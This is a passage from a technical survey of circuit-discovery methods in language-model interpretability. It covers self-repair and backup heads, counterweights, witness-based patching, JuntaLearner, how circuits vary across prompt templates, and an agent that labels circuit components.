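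Suppose, for illustration, that the correct token's logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and the scale ratio S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31 instead of −0.5. The 2% change in scale offsets more than a third of the loss, even though no later head or MLP block responds.

The kind of ablation affects how often the scale shrinks. For head 11.2 in Pythia-160M, it shrank on 91% of the selected tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and all of them under zero ablation. Rushing and Nanda give around 30% as a rough indication of layer normalisation's average contribution, but they describe this figure sometimes as a share of the head's direct effect and sometimes as a share of the self-repair. If a model repairs half of a direct effect of 1, layer normalisation contributes 0.3 on the first reading and 0.15 on the second.

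Rushing and Nanda traced much of the response in the last MLP block to a small number of neurons. These neurons normally counteract the head, and they do so less when it is missing. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the most active repairing neuron made up for 10% of head 30.8's direct effect in over 40% of cases. Rushing and Nanda don't report how much of the repair these neurons account for overall, because small changes to the experiment could alter that share. The neurons also differ between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important for repair on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

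Rushing and Nanda also speculate about why later heads might take over. Each layer may refine a draft of the prediction held in the residual stream. Several heads could then do the same job, and whichever acts first would leave a signal that the job is done. In support, they found that the IOI backups also copy names in ordinary text, and that the backups start copying names on IOI prompts when given the residual stream that the name movers normally read. But previous token and induction heads don't seem to have such replacements, so the idea can't cover every kind of head.

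### Copy suppression

The negative name movers add to the apparent repair because they lower the correct name's score less once the name movers are removed. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation based on a head in GPT-2 small that lowers the score of whatever token the model is currently predicting. On an IOI prompt, the name movers make "Mary" the leading prediction, so the head lowers the score of "Mary". Without the name movers, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly, so the head lowers its score less.

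Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues' results fit this account, because head 10.7 stopped hurting the prediction after they ablated the name movers. Removing S-Inhibition head 8.6 halved the harm from both negative name movers, to 0.62 for head 10.7 and 0.41 for head 11.10. This may be because the name movers then write "Mary" less strongly. But head 8.6 may also steer the negative heads' attention directly, and we can't tell from the halving alone which explanation is right.

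A head can help the model by lowering a name's score. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examined three models, with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, and identified the head in each that most helps the model prefer the right name to the repeated one. All three heads attend strongly to the second mention of the repeated name and lower that name's score, as head 19.1 does in GPT-2 Medium.

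### Backups or counterweights

McGrath and colleagues point out that erasure and true replacement can both make an important component look unimportant. If the backup in the small example is replaced with a counterweight that always writes −0.75 × primary, the clean output is 4 − 3 = 1, and patching the primary lowers it to 0. The drop is 1, the same as with the backup, although no other component takes over the primary's function.

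Other patches distinguish the backup from the counterweight. Giving the counterweight its counterfactual value of 0 raises the output from 1 to 4, while patching the backup changes nothing. The two also respond differently when the primary is only partly reduced. As the primary falls from 4 to 3 to 2, the backup writes 0, 0 and 1, while the counterweight moves steadily from −3 to −2.25 to −1.5.

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) used partial changes to argue that apparent self-repair is mostly the release of counterweights. They asked models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, whether short factual statements were true or false. They paired each true statement with a false one that differed in a single attribute. In every model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the effect on the verdict.

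The researchers moved the output of these core neurons in steps from its value on one statement towards its value on the partner, and measured the contribution of later units at each step. They described each unit's contribution by a straight line,

E(λ) = own + γλ

where λ is 1 on the original statement, 0 halfway to the partner and −1 at the partner's value. The term *own* is what the unit contributes at the halfway point, and γ is how strongly its contribution depends on the core neurons. A negative γ marks a counterweight, because the unit helps the verdict more as the core signal weakens.

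Of the 81 units that the core neurons could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted to three steps predicted two intermediate steps fairly well, with R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the same law, and all seven were counterweights.

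These results are evidence against the idea that most compensating units switch on only after a failure. But the researchers selected units whose weights favour or suppress words for truth and falsity, and they studied one kind of question at one token position. Their definition of a counterweight also includes some heads that have no effect in the intact model, because a positive *own* and a negative γ can cancel at λ = 1. Head 10.2 has almost no effect in the intact model, so it could be either a counterweight or a unit that switches on only after a failure. Head 11.2, which hurts the intact model and helps after the ablation, looks more like a counterweight.

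Ahmad and colleagues found that layer normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response they checked, far below Rushing and Nanda's 30%, but the two studies used different interventions. Rushing and Nanda replaced a whole head's output with its output from unrelated text. This often removes a contribution that agreed with the rest of the residual stream, which shrinks the stream's scale. Ahmad and colleagues swapped one or two neurons' values between nearly identical statements, which does not necessarily shrink it.

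### Freezing or recomputing

Freezing later components isolates a head's direct effect. In the small example, the primary's measured effect is then the full 4. But in this run the primary is missing while the backup still writes 0, a combination that never occurs when the model runs on the clean prompt. Components further on may react to it in ways unrelated to the task.

Freezing also hides the effects of heads that act through other heads. The S-Inhibition heads matter because they redirect the name movers' attention, so freezing the name movers would remove most of an S-Inhibition head's effect. Path patching is a compromise, because it freezes other attention heads in only one of its runs and never freezes MLP blocks. The "direct" effects it measures therefore still include any erasure by later MLP blocks.

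Recomputing every later component after a patch shows how the model responds to losing the patched component. That is the right measure for someone who plans to disable the component, but it understates what the component does in the intact model. Rushing and Nanda think this seldom misleads a circuit search badly, because importance is so unevenly distributed that a component can lose much of its score and still stand out. The search is more likely to miss borderline components and those that the model compensates for completely.

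Later components' response to a patch may be a side effect of the experiment, because developers don't train models to cope with missing parts. To limit this, Rushing and Nanda suggest using path patching, freezing layer normalisation, or avoiding zero ablation. An experimenter can also measure each component's effect twice, once with later components frozen and once with them recomputed. The difference is the part of the effect that comes from later components responding.

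### Patching sets of components

Neither option reveals a dormant backup when the experimenter patches one component at a time. Patching several components together does, but the number of possible sets grows quickly with their size. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of attention heads and 487,344 sets of three.

Whole groups of heads can interact strongly. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues lowered the logit difference by 4.75 when they ablated the 26 heads of the IOI circuit, but by only 3.68 when they ablated all 144 heads. Ablating only the heads outside the circuit lowers the logit difference by 1.44. Ablating them after the circuit has been ablated raises it by 1.08, because they then push the model towards the wrong name. The interaction between the two groups is therefore −2.52.

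Gong and colleagues avoid most of the combinations by asking the researcher to supply the primary heads. Their method, conditional co-ablation (CoAx), measures the effect of ablating each other head, once with the primaries present and once with them removed, and ranks heads by how much the effect grows. In the small example, the backup's effect grows from 0 to 3, while an irrelevant head's effect would stay at 0. Gong and colleagues prove that scores based only on a single component's activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact model can fail to distinguish a backup from an irrelevant head.

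On the IOI task, CoAx separated the eight documented backups from other heads with an AUC of 0.941, where 0.5 is chance. The best method that used only the intact model reached 0.665. To check that the result depended on which heads they removed, the researchers instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage at similar depths, and the AUC fell to 0.40. Adding CoAx's highest-ranked heads to the circuit reduced its incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24.

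Gong and colleagues found that adding the heads CoAx selected also improved circuits in eight other models more than adding the same number of random heads did. But CoAx works only if the researcher already knows the primary heads. Noising can rank a primary such as head 9.9 below less important heads, so an error in finding the primaries may carry over to the search for backups. A high AUC also doesn't show that the selected heads are backups, because the reference list includes the three heads that hardly changed in Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues' test.

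Another approach fixes the possible kinds of interaction in advance. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) sorts connections into AND gates, OR gates and "ADDER" gates, whose inputs add up. In the IOI circuit, the AND gates mostly combined heads with different roles. The OR gates usually joined roles in nearby layers, where the name movers and their backups are. Searching for these gates is easier than searching every possible set, but the scheme may misdescribe a head like 11.2, whose effect changes sign when other heads are missing.

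Compiled models are a poor test of any of these methods. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues measured how much each component interacts with the rest of the model in 129 Tracr programs, and in 99 of them the interaction was effectively zero for every component. A method could therefore recover those programs perfectly and still fail on models with backup components.

### Holding witnesses fixed

Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, borrow a solution from philosophical work on causation. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have broken it anyway, so comparing the two outcomes suggests that her throw made no difference. But if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle, her throw does make a difference. The fact held fixed is called a witness.

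In a language model, witnesses are components downstream of the patched ones. The experimenter holds each witness at its value on the run's original prompt, so that it can't compensate, and lets the remaining components recompute. In the small example, holding the backup at 0 restores the primary's drop of 4. The researchers usually don't know which components to hold, so they average over many random choices of witnesses.

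This reversed the ranking of the two IOI groups:

| Group | Noising effect without witnesses | Noising effect averaged over witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 0.14 | 1.16 |
| Backup name movers | 0.74 | 0.60 |

The backup heads appear about five times as important as the name movers they back up when witnesses are not used, but with witnesses, the name movers have about twice the effect of the backups.

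Holding a witness fixed is still a form of freezing, so it can create the same unnatural combinations. It can also hide the effect of a head that works through the witness. Averaging over random choices of witness reduces this second problem because some choices leave that route unfrozen.

### JuntaLearner

Averaging over sets and witnesses by brute force takes too many runs in a large model, so Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues developed JuntaLearner, which learns which sets are worth testing. Each head has an adjustable number that determines how likely the program is to select it. The program then repeats four steps:

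1. Draw several sets of k heads, favouring those with higher numbers.
2. Choose witnesses for each set, if the settings call for any.
3. Patch each set with counterfactual values and measure how far the logit difference falls.
4. Use gradients to raise the numbers of heads that make the fall larger.

The set size k shrinks during training, from 20 to 10, 6, 3 and finally 1 for GPT-2 small. Large sets can contain both a primary head and its backup, which exposes their joint effect. Smaller sets then help separate their contributions. The program ranks heads by summing their gradients over the whole run, with a cap on how much any one step can contribute.

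Besides faithfulness, the researchers measure a circuit's necessity, which they call "kill". Let Y(S) be the average logit difference after patching the set S. Then

kill = (Y(nothing) − Y(circuit)) / (Y(nothing) − Y(all heads))

A score of 1 means that patching the circuit does as much damage as patching every head. The score can be higher. For the earlier IOI figures, it is 4.75 / 3.68, or about 1.29.

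A circuit can also have a high kill score because it contains general-purpose heads that many tasks need. To detect this, the researchers patch the same heads on other tasks and calculate

net = min(1, kill) − average damage to the other tasks

where damage is the kill score on each of those tasks, with improvements counted as zero. If a circuit has a kill score of 0.8 and the same patch causes an average damage of 0.3 elsewhere, its net score is 0.5.

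They tested JuntaLearner on five tasks in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives average scores across the fifteen combinations of task and model, and higher is better. Growing a circuit from one head to two counts as much in these averages as growing it from ten to twenty, so they favour methods that find the important heads early. MAttr (Matryoshka Attribution), which Arora and colleagues introduced in 2026, learns by patching everything outside the circuit.

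| Method | Kill | Faithfulness | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, tuned for each task and score | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Noising one head at a time | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| EAP | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| MAttr | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| EAP-IG | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 |

With one setting per model, JuntaLearner hardly improves on noising single heads. The tuned version does better, especially on net. However, the researchers tried 24 to 76 configurations for each combination of model and task and chose among them by the same scores that the table reports, so a new user should expect a smaller advantage.

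The results also give little reason to use witnesses in practice. None of the three default settings holds any witnesses fixed. Holding all the eligible ones fixed lowered every score in GPT-2 small and Llama, and in Qwen3 it improved net but lowered kill and faithfulness. Scores may have dropped because this blocks too many of the heads through which earlier heads normally act. Shrinking the set size was more useful, and improved all three scores in every model compared with training on single heads throughout.

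JuntaLearner's clearest advantage is speed on large models. Noising tests each head separately, while JuntaLearner uses a fixed number of runs regardless of the number of heads. On Llama's slowest task, JuntaLearner took 14 to 16 minutes to train, compared with 97 minutes for noising. On the two smaller models, JuntaLearner was two to eight times slower than noising.

Training for necessity also doesn't guarantee the most faithful circuit. On MIB, a single untuned run of JuntaLearner beat MAttr on kill and net, but MAttr's small circuits recovered the behaviour sooner. The main experiments covered only attention heads, so they don't show how well the method handles late MLP blocks, which produced nearly all the compensation at layer 23 of the Chinchilla model.

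## Whether a circuit holds for other prompts

Most tests of a circuit use prompts from the same templates that researchers used to find it. Wang and colleagues' circuit accounts for most of GPT-2 small's average preference for the right name on 15 templates, but the IOI task can take many other forms. If the model uses different components for those forms, "the IOI circuit" is only the circuit for those 15 templates.

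### The IOI task in new formats

*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani et al., 2024) tests the circuit on prompts where its supposed algorithm should fail. The algorithm discards the repeated name and outputs the other, so it should have nothing to output when both names are repeated. The paper's DoubleIO prompts repeat the recipient's name too, as in "Mary and John went to the store. Mary was tired. John gave a drink to". Its TripleIO prompts mention the recipient three times.

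GPT-2 small still did fairly well. On 200 DoubleIO prompts its logit difference averaged 2.14, which corresponds to preferring the right name about 89% of the time. But the circuit did better than the full model, with a logit difference 129% of the model's on DoubleIO and 259% on TripleIO, compared with 90% on ordinary IOI prompts.

This is likely because the circuit includes the duplicate token and induction heads only at the second "John". It therefore carries the signal that John is repeated but not that Mary is, while the full model has both signals. Nainani and colleagues call the circuit's unexpected success "S2 hacking", after S2, the second mention of the subject.

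On the new prompts, the model reused every head from the original circuit and needed only 10 or 20 more edges, depending on the format. The heads generalise better than the algorithm that researchers had attributed to them. Someone who checked only which heads matter would have concluded that the circuit had not changed.

The circuit can also fail on prompts in the original format. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examined the inputs on which a circuit's output differs most from the full model's. For both the IOI and Docstring circuits, the difference on the worst inputs was far from the average. Some failures followed a pattern. The IOI circuit did badly in romantic contexts, and the Docstring circuit tended to pick up a parameter called "file" from the counterfactual prompt. Other failures looked random. The researchers suggest including worst-case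 inputs in the circuit search to find a more robust circuit.

Averages also barely reflect whether a circuit reproduces the model's mistakes. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) examines whether the IOI circuit reproduces the wrong names that GPT-2 small sometimes chooses, and searches for heads and positions to add so that it does. The model made only 225 errors on a held-out set of 26,000 prompts, so a circuit that always chose the right name would agree with it on more than 99% of the prompts while reproducing none of its errors.

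### Drawing new prompts from the same templates

Researchers often compare circuits with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of edges two circuits share by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 100 edges each that share 60 have 140 distinct edges in total, so their index is 60/140, or 0.43. Identical circuits score 1. The score expected by chance depends on the circuits' size. Two random circuits that each contain 2.5% of a model's edges would score about 0.013.

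Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, study three kinds of variance. Resampling variance is the change in a circuit when the researcher draws new prompts from the same templates. Rephrasing variance is the change in a circuit when the prompts are worded differently. Sample-wise variance is how much a circuit's faithfulness varies from prompt to prompt. Méloux and colleagues had reported the first two in 2025 for EAP-IG.

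Wu and colleagues reduce resampling variance with a new score, conductance-based edge attribution patching (CEAP). EAP-IG multiplies the total change in an edge's signal by the average gradient, as if the signal changed by the same amount at every step from the counterfactual prompt to the clean one. CEAP multiplies each step's gradient by the change that actually occurs in that step:

CEAP score = Σ (aₖ₊₁ − aₖ) · ∇M(xₖ)

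where xₖ is the k-th blend of the prompts, aₖ is the edge's signal on that blend, and ∇M is the gradient of the behaviour's measure with respect to that signal.

An example adapted from the paper's proof shows the difference. Two edges, A and B, contribute separately to the output, and the prompt changes in three equal steps.

| Step | Change in A's signal | Gradient for A | Change in B's signal | Gradient for B |
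|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |

A changes the output by 1/3 + 0 + 1/3 = 0.67, and B changes it by 1. CEAP gives exactly these scores. EAP-IG multiplies A's total change of 5/3 by its average gradient of 2/3 and gets 1.11, so it wrongly ranks A above B. This happens because most of A's change occurs while the output is insensitive to it.

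Wu and colleagues prove that CEAP always ranks such separate contributions correctly and that EAP-IG may not. The proof doesn't cover all of a transformer's computation, because components also multiply one another's signals. Also, when a tester ablates the edges outside a circuit, the signals inside it no longer pass through the values CEAP used to compute its scores.

To measure stability on subject–verb agreement, IOI and greater-than, the researchers drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 for each task, found a circuit from each sample, and compared all six pairs of circuits. They repeated this in two GPT-2 models and two Pythia models. CEAP's circuits overlapped with one another at least as much as EAP-IG's did, and often more, but they were not consistently more faithful. Both methods used 200 blends, while Hanna and colleagues had found five sufficient for EAP-IG, so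 these results don't establish how stable CEAP is with little compute.

### Extreme scores on single prompts

Miller and colleagues found that the IOI circuit's faithfulness varies enormously between prompts. Wu and colleagues still got extreme faithfulness scores when they found a separate circuit for every prompt. This suggests that averaging doesn't fully explain the variation, although edges chosen for their average effect may suit some prompts better than others.

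Unfaithfulness is the distance between a circuit's faithfulness and 1. For one agreement prompt, it was 0.27 with 31 edges but rose to about 80 at some larger sizes. Calculating the score for this prompt involves dividing by a number close to zero, which can also produce extreme scores on IOI. Without that division, the circuit's error tends to be smaller on prompts like this one.

The circuits also recover a smaller share of the behaviour on these prompts, so the small denominator is only part of the explanation. Wu and colleagues attribute the smaller share to what they call selective contribution scaling. When the model's preference is stronger, the contributions of the most important edges grow a lot, while those of the many minor edges hardly grow. When the preference is weak, the minor edges that the circuit leaves out therefore contribute a larger share of the total.

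They conclude that most of this variance is harmless, and recommend adding up the behaviour over all prompts before dividing, which gives weak prompts less influence. This avoids the extreme percentages, but it lets errors in opposite directions cancel out, as the original IOI score did. A small denominator also doesn't seem to explain the failures in romantic contexts, where the circuit's output itself was very different from the model's.

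### Different templates, different circuits

Rephrasing had a much larger effect than resampling. Wu and colleagues took 1,000 agreement prompts from 15 pairs of templates, such as "The [noun] next to the [nouns]" and "The [nouns] said the [noun]", and used CEAP to find GPT-2 small's circuit for each prompt. They chose a circuit size at which the average unfaithfulness was below 0.2. The templates fell into two groups whose circuits had almost no edges in common, although circuits within each group overlapped substantially. A circuit based on one prompt is bound to contain some noise, but noise is unlikely to explain the difference between the groups because it would also have reduced the overlap within each one.

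Circuits also depended on the template in the IOI and greater-than tasks, in both GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. The IOI evidence for GPT-2 small is weaker, because the average unfaithfulness was still above 0.2 with 6,000 edges, about a fifth of the model's edges. In the greater-than task, the sentence stays the same, and the "templates" seem to be groups of starting years with the same tens digit. The circuits changed gradually from group to group instead of forming separate clusters.

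Wu and colleagues infer that the model uses redundant algorithms where a person would use one. But the agreement templates also require different steps. In "The teachers the parent", the last word determines the verb. In "The senators like to watch television shows and", the model must carry the subject's number from the second word to the end. An attention head that moves this information is needed only for the second prompt, even if the model then chooses the verb the same way for both. This difference between templates could explain at least part of the low overlap.

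The researchers ran each of these two prompts with the other's circuit. The circuits had 712 and 754 edges and shared 164, a Jaccard index of 0.126. The table gives the probability of the right verb form minus that of the wrong one.

| Prompt | Full model | Its own circuit | The other prompt's circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The senators like to watch television shows and | 0.353 | 0.336 | 0.257 |
| The teachers the parent | 0.120 | 0.072 | −0.224 |

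The exchange worked fairly well in one direction and failed in the other. Wu and colleagues interpret the negative score as a circuit pushing the model toward the wrong verb form, and warn that a change to a circuit found on some prompts could have the opposite effect on others. But a circuit that contributed nothing could also produce a negative score, because every edge outside the circuit carries its signal from the counterfactual prompt, "The teachers the parents", which calls for the other verb form. Comparing −0.224 with the full model's score on the counterfactual prompt would distinguish the two explanations.

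Franco and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about IOI in 2026 with a different method, ACC++, which uses a single run and no patching to trace the signals that determine where heads attend. In GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B, they found that the circuits for individual prompts clustered into what they call prompt families. These families followed differences between templates, such as the order of the names. Franco and colleagues propose studying circuits for templates rather than for whole tasks.

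Wu and colleagues are less satisfied with that solution, because nobody can list every template in which a task may appear. They suggest defining a task as the set of prompts that use the same circuit. This definition is based on how the model works rather than how people classify prompts, but it needs a rule for when two circuits count as the same. That rule is hard to set when circuits change gradually, as they do for the greater-than task.

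### Whether sparse training merges the circuits

A model with few connections might not have enough of them to form a separate circuit for every template. Wu and colleagues tested this on models from earlier research whose training had forced most weights to zero. They used two Python tasks: closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark, and predicting what follows `else` or `elif`. Every circuit contained about 5.2% of the model's edges, and the table gives the average Jaccard index between circuits from different templates.

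| Model | Quotation marks | `else` or `elif` |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (dense) | 0.369 | 0.393 |
| Sparse, 14.8 million nonzero weights | 0.306 | 0.363 |
| Sparse, 3.7 million | 0.312 | 0.392 |
| Sparse, 0.9 million | 0.342 | 0.450 |

The sparse model with 3.7 million nonzero weights is closest to the dense model in overall prediction error, and its circuits overlap no more than the dense model's. Among the sparse models, overlap rises as the number of nonzero weights falls. But overlap between circuits for the two tasks also rises, so the sparsest models may be reusing the same components for unrelated purposes. Wu and colleagues found no strong evidence that sparsity solves the problem.

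### Different edges with the same function

Two circuits with low overlap may still compute the same thing. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* by varying only how common the words were, keeping the task and sentence form fixed.

Their main task was copying. Each prompt contains five random words, a sixth word that serves as the answer, ten distracting words, and then the first five again, after which the model should repeat the answer. The researchers divided words into bands by their frequency in the model's training data. The main comparison used four bands with matching word lengths, plus a control condition that drew words from all four in proportion to their frequency. They ran ACDC three times per condition on each of five Pythia models, with new words and prompts each time. This produced 75 circuits and took about 736 GPU hours.

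Circuits from different word-frequency bands differed considerably. In Pythia-1.4B, they had an average Jaccard index of 0.366. But circuits from separate runs on the same band had an index of only 0.385, so most of the difference came from rerunning the search rather than from word frequency. The gap between the same-band and different-band indices was statistically reliable in all five models but never exceeded 0.032.

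Bayat Makou and colleagues then tested how much of the full circuits' accuracy the shared edges could recover. Edges that appeared in all five conditions recovered between 14% and 71%, with the lowest share in the largest model. Edges that appeared in at least three of the five recovered at least 99% in every model above 70 million parameters. No single run identifies this large common core of edges.

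Circuits also worked on prompts that were not used to find them. On prompts from another run in the same band, a circuit's accuracy was between 99.0% and 101.7% of its accuracy on its own prompts. Circuits transferred less evenly between bands. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two bands of rarer words reached 92.1% accuracy on more common words, while circuits from the bands of more common words reached only 71.7% on rarer ones. The researchers attribute this difference to circuit size, since circuits for rare words contained more edges.

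They also started with the edges shared by all five conditions and added a band's own edges. In Pythia-1.4B, this raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on that band and by 73.3 points on the others. Across the five models, the gain on other bands was 81–97% of the gain on the band whose edges were added. The added edges seem to be all the edges in that band's circuit that aren't shared by all five conditions, although the paper describes them as edges found in only one condition. The gains equal the whole gap between the shared edges and the full circuits, and the paper elsewhere says that edges found in only one condition contribute almost nothing. The large gains on other bands are less surprising if many of the added edges also appear in those bands' circuits.

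In another experiment, which did not use the circuits, the researchers replaced the residual stream at the last token with its value from a prompt in another band. In models with at least 160 million parameters, this made the model give the other prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, about as often as when both prompts came from the same band. The replacement worked best in late layers, where the stream may already contain the answer. The result shows that the model represents the answer in compatible ways across bands, but it could still compute the answer differently in each band.

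### A control with two known mechanisms

To check whether these tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of each prompt determines whether the model should copy a word from the prompt or ignore the prompt and give an answer memorised during training. Seven models learned both rules. In six of those, ablating the attention heads after the first layer damaged copying but not recall of memorised answers, while ablating the MLP blocks in those layers did the reverse.

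The researchers ran the same circuit search and transfer tests on these six models. The table compares circuits found in separate runs for the same rule with circuits found for different rules.

| Comparison | Average Jaccard index | Accuracy on the other circuit's prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Same rule, separate runs | 0.789 | Almost unchanged |
| Different rules | 0.211 | 57.7% |

Circuits of these sizes would have an index of about 0.141 by chance. The circuits' accuracy on the other rule's prompts is close to guessing, because the test offers a choice between the two rules' answers. Adding the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. The tests can therefore detect separate mechanisms that are this distinct, but a small model trained to have two rules is an easier case than a pretrained model, whose mechanisms may overlap.

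Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated the main comparison on subject–verb agreement, asking models to choose "is" or "are" when a noun nearer the verb differed in number from the subject. Circuits again transferred well between frequency bands, and edges found in at least three of five conditions recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. Pythia-410M was the only model whose circuits did better on their own band by a statistically reliable margin, which was 1.9 percentage points. The earlier finding that rare words have larger circuits did not hold on this task.

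### Scoring by component or by edge

The method used to score a circuit can hide differences like these. Suppose a circuit includes one of a head's 100 outgoing edges. Edge-level scoring keeps the clean signal on that edge and ablates the other 99. Source-level scoring, which Bayat Makou and colleagues say most circuit studies use, keeps the clean signal on all 100 because the head belongs to the circuit.

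For the edges shared by all five conditions in Pythia-1.4B, accuracy was about 12% with edge-level scoring and 97% with source-level scoring. A researcher using source-level scoring would have concluded that these edges were nearly sufficient by themselves, when most of the accuracy came from edges the search had not selected in every condition. The difference between the two scores was largest in this model, at 85 percentage points, and smallest in Pythia-70M, at 22 points.

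Keeping unselected edges can also lower a score, as it did for the IOI circuit, because those edges may carry harmful signals. In either case, the score does not test the proposed circuit.

A circuit's accuracy also depends on the search method. At the same size, EAP-IG's circuits reached 24% accuracy in Pythia-70M and 2% in Pythia-1.4B, compared with 42% and 88% for ACDC's. EAP-IG needed 1.5 to 5 times as many edges to recover at least half of the model's accuracy. Even so, its circuits had no consistent advantage on their own frequency band, so the finding that circuits transfer does not depend on ACDC alone.

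### Whether the results conflict

Wu and colleagues conclude that models use different circuits for different prompts, while Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that different circuits can implement the same mechanism. These conclusions are compatible because the studies changed different things. Bayat Makou and colleagues changed word frequency, which leaves every step of the copying task the same. Wu and colleagues changed the sentence form, which can move the deciding word, add a distracting noun or remove the need to carry information forward. A model could easily keep the same mechanism after the first change and use a different one after the second.

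The size of the structural differences also fits this account. In the copying study, circuits from different bands overlapped almost as much as circuits from repeated runs. In the agreement study, circuits overlapped substantially within each group of templates but hardly at all between groups, a difference that repeated sampling alone would not produce.

Wu and colleagues based their claim mainly on circuit overlap, and they exchanged circuits between only one pair of prompts. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested transfer systematically but used a single sentence form for each task, so neither study shows whether circuits from the two groups of agreement templates perform the same function. Researchers could extract several circuits from each template, test every circuit on every other template with edge-level scoring, and check how much accuracy it loses compared with a second circuit from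 the same template. Good transfer would suggest that the model has interchangeable circuits, while poor transfer would support Wu and colleagues' interpretation.

High overlap can also mislead. Franco and colleagues found that an IOI head, such as a name mover, can keep its general role across templates while carrying entirely different internal signals, as Bayat Makou and colleagues point out. A list of shared heads would not reveal that difference. On DoubleIO prompts, the model reused every head in the original circuit, yet that circuit no longer matched the model's behaviour.

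### More than one valid circuit

Even with fixed prompts, there may be no single correct circuit to find. Méloux and colleagues showed this in 2025 with networks trained on Boolean functions and small enough that every candidate circuit could be checked. They found many circuits that reproduced the network's output without error, and many of those had several valid interpretations. When they instead started from an algorithm and looked for a matching set of signals in the network, several different algorithms matched. The number of valid explanations grew rapidly with network size.

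The Pythia results suggest that the problem also occurs in language models, although nobody can check every circuit in one. ACDC keeps only some of the edges that can substitute for one another, so a small change in the prompts can change which ones it keeps. This explains how circuits that share little more than a third of their edges can perform equally well. The intact model may not use all the routes in these circuits, because a route that a circuit relies on in isolation may contribute little when every other component is present.

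Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running a search at least three times, or at least five times for models with a billion or more parameters, and keeping the edges that most runs select. Combining runs raised accuracy by about five percentage points. It removes edges that appear by chance, but it can also discard real alternatives, such as backup heads, that each appear in only a few runs. Repeated runs on one template don't show how the model handles another, so researchers need to keep some templates out of the search and test the finished circuit on those.

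## Working out what each component does

Repeated searches and held-out templates can show that a subgraph is stable, but it is still only a list of components and edges. The list shows that GPT-2 small depends on head 9.9 for the IOI task, but not what the head does. Wang and colleagues claim that head 9.9 copies whichever name it attends to. This is an explanation because it predicts how the head will behave in untested sentences. Researchers also have to group the components, since seven roles are much easier to follow than 26 heads.

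### How a label can fail

Researchers base most labels on attention patterns, projections onto the vocabulary and targeted patching. An attention pattern shows which positions a head reads from, but not what the head does with the information. For example, name movers and negative name movers both attend to "Mary", but they have opposite effects on that name's score.

The logit lens, which Hanna and colleagues used on the greater-than circuit, turns a component's output h into probabilities for the next token:

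p = softmax(W LN(h))

where LN is the final layer normalisation and W is the matrix that converts the residual stream into logits. This works well for components that write directly to the prediction. A previous token head writes mainly for later heads, so its output may not favour any meaningful words.

Targeted patching, such as the test that varied names and positions for the S-Inhibition heads, can't reveal a property that the researcher didn't think to vary.

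A component's label can be uncertain. In a 2024 study of the IOI task in Pythia-160M, Tigges and colleagues called head 2.6 a previous token head. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues rechecked this label in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* after automated experiments didn't consistently show the expected pattern. On 150 examples of ordinary text, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. It is the only head in the circuit with that label, so the account of the circuit's three induction heads depends on it. But the label described the head's behavior on IOI prompts, and the head may still attend to the previous token at the one position where the circuit needs it to.

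A label for a group of heads can also fit some of them badly. In the entity tracking task, LLaMA-7B is told which object is in each of several boxes and completes a phrase such as "Box F contains the". Earlier researchers had labelled 40 heads "value fetchers", which supposedly attend to the right object and copy it to the end. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues tested all 40 on 500 examples. Head 15.5 attended most to the right object in 90% of cases, but head 14.13 did so in only 2%, and 28 of the 40 heads did so in less than half. The output of head 24.5 most favoured a wrong object from the prompt in 66% of cases. These heads may still help with the task, but "value fetcher" doesn't accurately describe all of them.

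### Giving the job to an agent

These failures were discovered because Haklay, Prakash and colleagues had built an agent to do the labelling. The agent was a language model, Claude Opus 4.1, that could run experiments and use the results to choose the next ones. A person gave it the components of a known circuit and 20 prompts for the task, so it didn't have to find the circuit.

The agent studied one component at a time. It could request attention patterns, logit lens results, patching experiments and the position of each token. In each round, it analysed the latest results, proposed several hypotheses and designed experiments to distinguish between them, often with new prompts. Afterwards, Claude sorted the components into groups using only the written descriptions.

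For example, the agent tested head 9.9 on sentences about talking instead of giving, and on others about companies instead of people. It concluded that the head promotes the person who isn't acting, and does so only for human names. It also concluded that the head's output carries structural information rather than the identity of a name, which is hard to reconcile with the head's high copy score.

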